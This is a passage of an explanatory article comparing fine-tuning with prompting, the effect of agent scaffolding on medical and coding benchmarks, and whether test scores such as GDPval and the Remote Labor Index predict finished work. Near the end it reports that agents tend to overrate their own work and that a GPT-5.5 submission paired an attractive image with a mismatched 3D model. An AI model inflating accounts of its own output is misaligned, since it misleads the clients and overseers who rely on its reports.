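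One possible remedy is to put the annotators' rules in the prompt, as Adl Zarabi and colleagues did in two of their eleven prompts. On the natural mix, the better of the two scored 0.35, compared with 0.45 for a prompt that told the model to act as an expert moderator. These were small models from 2024, and a stronger one might follow the rules better. But written rules rarely settle every case, and thousands of labelled posts also show how the annotators decided the cases the rules didn't cover.

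AG News may have a milder version of the same problem. A story about a software company's profits could reasonably go under business or technology. A model fine-tuned on 120,000 labelled stories can learn which label the test's creators would choose, while a prompted model has to guess.

Customer support offers a good comparison because one team tested both ordinary and company-specific labels. Dialpad, which sells business phone software, has its own list of 30 customer call outcomes, such as "call back" and "voicemail success". In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Dialpad researchers Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) fine-tuned thirteen open models on eight tasks. The table gives the results of training a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, for each task.

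| Task | Training examples | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer wants (27 public labels) | 26,872 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Outcome of a call (30 company labels) | 2,611 | 49.8 | 84.4 |
| Purpose of a call (a shortlist of company labels) | 1,596 | 44.0 | 57.5 |
| Answering questions from help articles | 200 | 47.8 | 39.4 |

The first three rows give the percentage of exact matches, and the last row measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The score for call outcomes improved by almost 35 points with a tenth as many examples as the public labels had. The score for call purpose, which also depends on company-specific labels, improved much less, so such labels don't guarantee a large gain. The model may have had less chance to learn the differences between purposes because Laskar and colleagues gave it a different shortlist for each call and fewer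 examples.

Fine-tuning helps small models most. On Dialpad's four internal tasks, it raised the average score of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, from 19.6 to 59.3, while a prompted model with 32 billion weights scored 53.1. Li and Wagle found something similar on Banking77, a test with 77 kinds of bank enquiry. Fine-tuning raised a 0.6-billion-weight model from 22.2% to 60.5%, but a 4-billion-weight model only from 69.0% to 75.2%. Prompted GPT-5.6 Sol beat both with 86.0%. However, Li and Wagle had trained their models on a mixture of tasks, and a model specialised in bank enquiries would have been harder to beat.

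### When training makes a model worse

Question answering scores probably fell because the model learned the style of Dialpad's 200 training examples, which differed from the test set in length, formatting and the way they cited articles. The training examples were simulated, while experts had written the test questions and answers. A measure based on shared words may exaggerate the fall, because it penalises correct answers written in a different style.

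The comparison is clearer when the task is judging other models' answers. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained models to score answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. They measured the correlation between the models' scores and the correct ones, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

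Fine-tuning on data generated by GPT models raised the English correlation of Latxa, a 70-billion-weight model, from 0.80 to 0.90 on a test built the same way. On a second test, with answers scored by people, fine-tuning lowered the English correlation from 0.59 to 0.44, and the Spanish and Basque correlations fell too. The model gave more fives with each round of training. Fine-tuning raised the correlation of an 8-billion-weight version of Latxa on both tests, but on the human-scored test this version stayed below the prompted larger model. Prompted GPT-5.2 had the highest correlation on that test, 0.68 in English.

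Fine-tuning can still do better than prompting when the data change. It did when Meher trained on attacks from before 2017 and tested on later ones, presumably because the database's coders kept using the same labels in much the same way. Zubiaga and colleagues changed both the kind of answer and the source of the scores, which is a much larger shift.

Training a model on one task can also make it worse at others. When Li and Wagle trained their 4-billion-weight model only to recognise what a customer wants, it gained almost 8 points on Banking77 but lost 6.5 on JevBench, partly because it now answered "yes" too often. Laskar and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in succession, and by the end its score on the first task had fallen from 99.5 to 25.9. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, it fell only to 78.6.

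Laskar and colleagues also found a cheap partial cure, which is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

The fully fine-tuned call-outcome model scored 84.4 on call outcomes but only 3.6 on listing the follow-up tasks from a call. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it scored 82.2 on call outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it scored 77.8 on call outcomes and 46.7 on listing follow-up tasks. This trade-off matters to a retailer that wants a single model to sort complaints and answer them, but not to one that only ever wants complaints sorted.

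### What 7,000 errors are worth

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 records to classify. The best prompted model in Meher's test, at 65.9% accuracy, would get 34,100 of them wrong. The weakest fine-tuned model, at 72.9%, would get 27,100 wrong, or 7,000 fewer. ConfliBERT would make nearly 14,000 fewer errors than the prompted model.

At the prices Meher gives, running Gemini 3 Flash over the 100,000 records would cost about $27. Fine-tuning Confli-mBERT took four hours on one graphics processor and cost $5 to $15. Meher concludes that fine-tuning is both better and cheaper, but that holds only for someone who already has the labels. Meher had 170,623, which the database's staff had produced over many years.

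For someone starting from scratch, most of the cost is labelling. If a person labels a record in 30 seconds and earns $20 an hour, each label costs about 17 cents.

| Labels needed for a 7-point gain | Hours of work | Cost | Cost per error avoided on 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 42 | $830 | $0.12 |
| 170,623 | 1,422 | $28,400 | $4.06 |

Nobody has shown that 5,000 labels would be enough for Meher's task, though results on Dialpad's call outcomes improved by far more than seven points with 2,611. Even at the lower price, whether the investment is worthwhile depends on the number of records. With 2,000 records instead of 100,000, the same 7-point gain avoids only 140 errors, at about $6 each. Avoiding an error isn't worth $6 if a colleague can correct the misfiled complaint in ten seconds, but it may be worth much more if the error would leave a product-safety complaint unread.

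The kind of error matters as well as the number. As Meher points out, random mistakes tend to obscure a trend rather than create a false one, so a historian counting bombings per year could tolerate quite a few. But Gemini's mistakes weren't random, and it hardly ever identified an "Unknown" attack correctly, so any count of such attacks would be badly off. Both methods also make so many errors that someone who needs each record to be right would still have to check them by hand.

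A trained model's lower running costs can eventually cover the cost of labelling its training data. At Valdes Gonzalez's prices for film reviews and the same 17 cents a label, 25,000 training examples would cost about $4,200, and the savings from using RoBERTa would cover this after roughly two million reviews. Few retailers get two million complaints, but a social network would pass that number quickly.

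A small, fast model can also be trained with little human labelling if a large model labels the training texts. The news-topic model in the South Slavic comparison was trained this way, on data that no person had labelled. The small model then draws category boundaries much as the large one does, so this method saves running costs but can't teach a company's own conventions unless someone corrects the labels.

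These prices don't account for how easy it is to edit a prompt when the retailer adds a complaint category. But the supplier of a commercial model can change or withdraw it at any time. Meher stresses that researchers need to reproduce their results years later, and a fine-tuned model on their own disk will still give the same answers.

### Models trained for a whole field

Developers can also adapt a model to a whole field, such as finance or medicine, rather than to a single task. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion weights that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. About half of the training text, some 363 billion tokens, was financial. The model beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks.

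GPT-4, a general model announced in the same month as BloombergGPT, soon outscored it on several financial tests. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's published scores. On ConvFinQA, a test that requires calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right with no worked examples, against BloombergGPT's 43%. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people, places and organisations, with an F1 of 61 to GPT-4's 57. General ability therefore helped most on tasks that needed reasoning, while specialised training still had some value on tasks that mainly needed consistent labels.

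In medicine, too, a prompted general model seemed to outperform a specialized one. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got GPT-4 to correctly answer 90.2% of the questions in MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%.

For each exam question, the method used a program to find the five most similar questions in a labelled training set and add them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them earlier. The program then asked GPT-4 the new question five times, with the answer options in different orders, and took the most common answer. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.7%, lower than Med-PaLM 2, so it needed the labelled questions and extra software to beat the medically fine-tuned model.

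More recent comparisons suggest that specialised pretraining still helps small models. ConfliBERT was pretrained on 33 million tokens of text about armed conflict before it was fine-tuned to recognise attack types. Confli-mBERT started from ModernBERT, a general model pretrained on two trillion tokens. On the full test of 37,709 attacks, ConfliBERT's accuracy was 79.3% and Confli-mBERT's was 75.5%. The two were almost equal on bombings, but on hijackings, which make up 0.4% of attacks, ConfliBERT's F1 was 0.70 and Confli-mBERT's was 0.37. Specialised pretraining apparently helps most where there are few labelled examples.

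Training for a particular language follows a similar pattern. Latxa is a version of Llama trained further on Basque. When Zubiaga and colleagues prompted the versions with 8 billion weights to judge Basque answers, Latxa's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the correct ones, and Llama's had 0.39. At 70 billion weights the two were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.73. On the Basque answers that people had scored, GPT-5.2 reached 0.61, while the larger Latxa reached at most 0.42 when prompted.

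### The models that nobody has compared

None of these studies included GPT-6, Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The most recent prompted model in any of them is GPT-5.6 Sol, which Li and Wagle compared with much smaller models they had trained for general decision-making. In Meher's test, where fine-tuning won most clearly, the Gemini and Claude models were the fast, cheap versions. A stronger model might do better on the same attacks, and so might a better prompt, including one optimized by software.

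A stronger model alone may not close the gap. GPT-5 came out a year after GPT-4o, yet the two had almost the same average rank in the South Slavic comparison, and GPT-4o was slightly ahead on the South Slavic texts alone. Better reasoning doesn't reveal what a particular group of coders meant by "Unknown". A fairer test would give a current frontier model the coders' full manual and several hundred of their past decisions, which now fit easily in a prompt, and compare it with a small model trained on all their past decisions.

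## How much of the usefulness comes from the software around the model

GPT-4 beat Google's medical model at exam questions in 2023 only with the help of extra software. In such cases, it's hard to tell whether a product does well because its model is good or because somebody has built clever software around an ordinary one. The difference matters to a buyer because anyone can switch to a better model when it comes out, but someone has to build the software for the job and keep it working.

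Researchers separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it, the scaffolding (which many of them call a harness), by changing one while keeping the other fixed. The effect of scaffolding ranges from almost nothing to more than the difference between two leading models, depending partly on what the scaffolding adds.

### What each kind of scaffolding repairs

Document search supplies facts that the model lacks. A program cuts a company's documents into passages, and a small model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and typically ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

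$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $d$ is a passage's vector. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program then pastes the highest-ranked passages into the prompt. *Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning for Pediatric Chest Radiology* describes a system that does this with clinical guidelines for children's chest X-rays. The retailer could use document search to give the model the rule that a lamp that arrives late and broken counts as damaged goods, if someone has written that rule down.

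The benefit of supplying information depends on what the model has already learned in training. When Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) gave GPT-4o the normal ranges for patients' test results, its rate of correct diagnoses rose by only 0.8% on average, probably because such ranges appeared many times in its pretraining data. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review, includes an experiment with a much larger effect. Researchers added a description of oral lichen planus, an inflammatory disease of the mouth, directly to the prompt, without a search step. They tested the models on 128 photographs, all of which showed the disease. With the description, GPT-4o recognised the disease in 77% of the photographs, up from 59%, and Claude Opus in 50%, up from 15%. On this set, a model that always answered "lichen planus" would have scored 100%, and the description may have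 made the models more likely to give that answer whatever the photograph showed.

Tools let a model use information and functions outside its text, such as the retailer's order records or a calculator. The prompt describes the available functions, and the model writes a request in a fixed format, for example the name of a lookup function and an order number. The surrounding program then runs the function and adds the result to the text. More tools aren't always better, since the model has to choose among them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case at the software company Vercel where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

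An agent loop lets a model fix mistakes that only show up when something runs. A coding agent edits a file, runs the project's tests, gets an error message and edits the file again. Without the loop, the model has to produce a working change without seeing any test results. The loop is less useful when the feedback doesn't point to the fix, and errors can build up over many steps. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding test with 642 tasks, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Failed agents had usually kept going rather than given up, so limiting the length of runs might save a good deal of money.

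Voting repairs random errors. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that at least two of three answers are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

However, a model without the retailer's rule will probably file the broken lamp under late delivery all three times, and voting won't correct the error. A reliable check helps more than a vote because the program can keep any answer that passes. Under the same assumptions, at least one of three answers is right with probability $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$. Good tests come close to providing such a check for code, but a reliable check on a complaint's category would require asking a person.

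### Rewriting the prompt automatically

The last kind of scaffolding repairs bad instructions. People usually improve a prompt by trying it and changing the wording to fix the mistakes. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program that does this automatically. It runs a prompt on some examples and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. A language model then diagnoses the failures in ordinary language and proposes a new prompt, which the program tests.

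GEPA keeps a set of prompts with different strengths, called a Pareto frontier, rather than only the prompt with the best average score. A prompt that handles refunds unusually well can stay in the set even if it does badly on billing, and GEPA can later combine what works in it with what works in a prompt that is good at billing.

The *GEPA* experiments compared this with a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a reward, $r_i$. It then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the group:

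$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each success gets a value of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. But the reward doesn't show why an attempt failed, so learning a task often takes thousands of attempts.

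GEPA learned much faster than GRPO, and its final scores were substantially higher than GRPO's after 24,000 attempts. It also beat MIPROv2, then the leading program for improving prompts, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. GEPA probably learned faster than GRPO largely because an error message or a faulty line of reasoning contains far more information than a single number.

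This result weakens the case for task-specific training, but GEPA still needs examples to score its attempts, and it can pass on only lessons that can be put into words. That may exclude conventions such as the terrorism database's use of "Unknown".

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is probably the most widely reported scaffolding of the past two years. Most medical tests of models provide all the facts of a case at once. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

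Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor, human or AI, starts with a few sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the doctor orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the doctor was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

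Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, which roughly means the patient would have received the same treatment. The researchers also add up the cost, at $300 per visit plus US prices for the tests.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
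- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. An optional budget tracker estimates what the tests will cost, so the panel can cancel some. The most accurate version runs several panels separately, and a final panel picks the best of their diagnoses.

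Nori and colleagues also ran the underlying models with only a short prompt that explained how to ask questions and order tests. OpenAI's o3 did almost as well with this prompt as it did inside the system.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3, short prompt | 78.6 | $7,850 |
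| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5 | $7,184 |

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Most of that advantage belongs to o3. The physicians and the standard panel are 62 points apart, and o3 with a short prompt covers almost 59 of them. The panel's remaining 3.3 points were not statistically significant, though the 6.9-point gain from running several panels was. (The comparison with physicians is rough, because they saw only the 56 most recent cases.)

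The system's clearer benefit with o3 was lower cost. The standard panel spent 40% less than o3 alone, and the version with a budget spent 69% less. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With the short prompt, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and spent $3,431 to reach the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

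MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained more. A study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, took 21 general-purpose models through 29 cases in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible conditions early on, when there was little information. This suggests why MAI-DxO helps, since its Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger roles are meant to improve that stage.

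Critics mostly objected to the comparison with doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, pointed out that the 21 physicians were generalists who could not consult textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft had banned searches because the published answers are online. The version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 partly met this objection by letting some physicians use references. Those physicians got 36% of the hardest cases right, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 83% for MAI-DxO, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO got 81% of them right. On more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

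The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that Microsoft tested the system with models from five companies, and that it did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IT Home adds that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from the underlying models, and the orchestration added to it. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, likewise concludes that most of the improvement comes from the models.

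The study didn't include specialist teams, who would normally handle the hardest cases. High scores on simulated patients also don't show that real patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with physicians' assessments.

### Changing the software or changing the model

Software engineering provides more comparisons because tests can check an agent's work automatically. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects scores for agents that fix real bugs in open-source projects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* uses results from HAL, a leaderboard that runs the same models in different scaffolds. The table lists their figures alongside those for o3 and gives the size of each effect in percentage points.

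| Source | Same model, different scaffolding | Effect | Same scaffolding, different model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | GPT-4o: 23.2% in SWE-agent, 38.8% in Agentless | 15.6 | SWE-agent: 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 73.2% with Claude Opus 4 | 24.2 |
| HAL | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 34% in a general scaffold, 68% in SWE-agent | 34 | SWE-agent: 46% with GPT-5, 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 |
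| Diagnosis | o3: 78.6% with a short prompt, 81.9% in MAI-DxO | 3.3 | Short prompt: 49.3% with GPT-4o, 78.6% with o3 | 29.3 |

The model matters more in two rows and the scaffolding in one, but the size of each effect depends on which alternatives are compared. HAL's general scaffold has to handle many kinds of task, while SWE-agent was made for code, so the 34-point difference shows how much a poorly suited scaffold can lower a score. The model comparisons in the other two rows span a generation or more. Including a very weak model also makes the model effect look very large. *AgentClinic*, an older test with simulated patients, ran 11 models in the same set-up, and scores ranged from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

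The survey's figures come from different teams, who may have spent different amounts of effort on each system. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison, and registered the predictions before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question:

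- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- A team of three roles, in which one plans, one acts and one reviews the progress.
- A planner that writes a complete plan before a fresh prompt carries it out.

On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong. ReAct's tools may partly explain its lower scores, because it had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool.

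Scaffolding can change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The web figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 0 to 0.58. Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks an agent completes without improving its total, so a retailer might find that two products with the same score fail on quite different complaints.

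Other studies disagree about whether the ranking of models depends on the scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations in which the order of the models reversed between scaffolds, while Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the order stayed stable.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

A capable model might be expected to plan, check its work and change course without software prompting it to. The results for MAI-DxO, which has a model play five doctors, fit this idea, because it added much less accuracy to o3 than to weaker models. The survey's coding results fit it too. GPT-4o's scores span almost 16 points, but those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though they mix two versions of the model. Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal loop, reached 76.8%, within a point of OpenHands, a full agent framework.

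More recent coding studies find much the same. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three open models in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool for typing commands, and in two scaffolds with separate tools for searching and editing files. The choice of scaffold mainly affected the cost.

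Outside coding, the pattern is less consistent. Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to scaffolding, but Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions. However, Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. A separate planning step may help less when that reasoning is on, as it normally is, because the model already plans at length before it acts.

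A small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how easily chance can be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. On 15 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop, ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models. GPT-4o completed four fewer tasks with ReAct than with the best scaffold, a difference of 27 percentage points, but repeating a run could change the result by two tasks.

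The strongest evidence that scaffolding still matters for current models is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. The model scored 62.7% in the organisers' neutral scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That 37-point gap is larger than any in the table of coding and medical results. A frontier model can therefore still gain a great deal from software that suits the task, although a company building software for one well-known test has a strong incentive to fit it closely to that test.

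Simple loops therefore seem to be nearly enough for coding, where the model can run its code and see error messages, but they are a less safe choice elsewhere. Even in coding, the scaffold can greatly affect token use. Vats and Golev found differences of up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. The simplest scaffold doesn't always use the fewest tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, which has more tools, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in each of the three scaffolds tested.

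## Do test scores predict finished jobs?

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, a test of office work. The same model scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. The gap is surprisingly large, since both tests compare the model's work with a professional's. For anyone thinking of handing a whole job to an agent, the more useful figure is the one from the test that more closely resembles their own work.

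### What tests leave out

A test is easiest to run when each task is short, the prompt contains everything the model needs and a program can mark the answer. Paid work rarely meets these conditions. Suppose the retailer asks an agent for a monthly report on complaints. The orders are in one system and the refunds in another, two spreadsheets give different figures for March, and the manager wants the report mainly to argue for a new courier but hasn't said so. A new employee would probably ask a few questions and show somebody a draft, but in most tests the agent gets one prompt and submits one answer.

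Untidy files alone seem to make tasks harder for models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval, which supplies only the relevant files, with APEX-Agents, which sets tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law in folders full of duplicates and unrelated documents. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours and APEX-Agents tasks only about two. The comparison is rough because the makers of APEX-Agents revised their tasks to make them harder for models.

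### The arithmetic of many steps

Long jobs also give an agent more chances to fail. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the probability of getting $n$ steps right in a row is $p^n$. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The same formula applies to repeated tasks. If the retailer's agent handles 90% of complaints correctly, the chance that it handles eight in a row correctly is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

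An agent that notices and fixes its errors can succeed more often than this calculation suggests. Suppose it still makes errors on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, so a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, since $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. But the agent can fix only errors that it can notice and undo. It can easily notice that a program has crashed, but it may not notice that it refunded the wrong customer until the right one complains.

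Failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every run, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

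A more recent coding test has a similar pattern. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, and three of its five failures were on the same task. For the retailer, this clustering of failures means that an agent that has handled one kind of refund well will probably continue to do so, but running it again may not help with the kinds it gets wrong.

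### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the closest of these tests to paid work, because nearly all its projects are jobs that someone had already been paid to do. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One job is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, starting from photographs.

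The professionals had spent an average of 29 hours on a project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200. The team kept 230 projects private so that developers couldn't train on them.

Three people compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

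In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Across all agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in one set of pictures a house looked different from one view to the next.

Scores have since risen quickly. The July figures in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

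| Date of results | Agent or model | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

Some of the increase comes from better scaffolding. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, while agents in July had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

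The model still matters a lot. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both had the improved set-up in July, and Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often, although it also had a larger budget ($150 per project, compared with $50 for GPT-5.5). If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, well above the median price of a human freelancer. Fable 5.2 succeeds far more often, which should make each acceptable project much cheaper.

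Even with Fable 5.2, a client would have to inspect every project and reject almost six in ten. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the inspection with another agent, which it had calibrated on earlier models. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. For a bathroom redesign, for instance, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To catch the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which agents also find difficult.

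The index isn't a representative sample of remote work. Because judges must be able to inspect the results in a web browser, it leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling and leaves out back-end programming (work on the parts of a website that visitors don't see). It therefore probably understates what agents can do with text and code. It also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to a client or a team, which may well be harder for agents.

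### Office tasks with complete instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary office work. It includes 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and property managers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices and the relevant international standards.

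For the 220 tasks in the public portion, other people from the same occupation compare the model's answer with a professional's without being told which is which, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 47.6%. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

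Newer models are mostly scored on GDPval-AA, a different version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses this version. Judges for GDPval-AA compare models with one another, and the results are turned into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. These ratings help a buyer choose between models, but they can't be converted into a success rate against professionals.

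GPT-5.5 does much better on GDPval than on freelance projects, probably because the two tests require different kinds of output. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can make by writing text and code. Freelance projects often require the model to judge a 3D shape, a video or a piece of music. The freelance projects also take people about four times as long on average. Both tests give complete instructions, so the instructions can't explain much of the difference.

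But complete instructions probably make both scores higher than they would be in an ordinary office. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context, a part of the job that the expert who writes a full prompt has already done.

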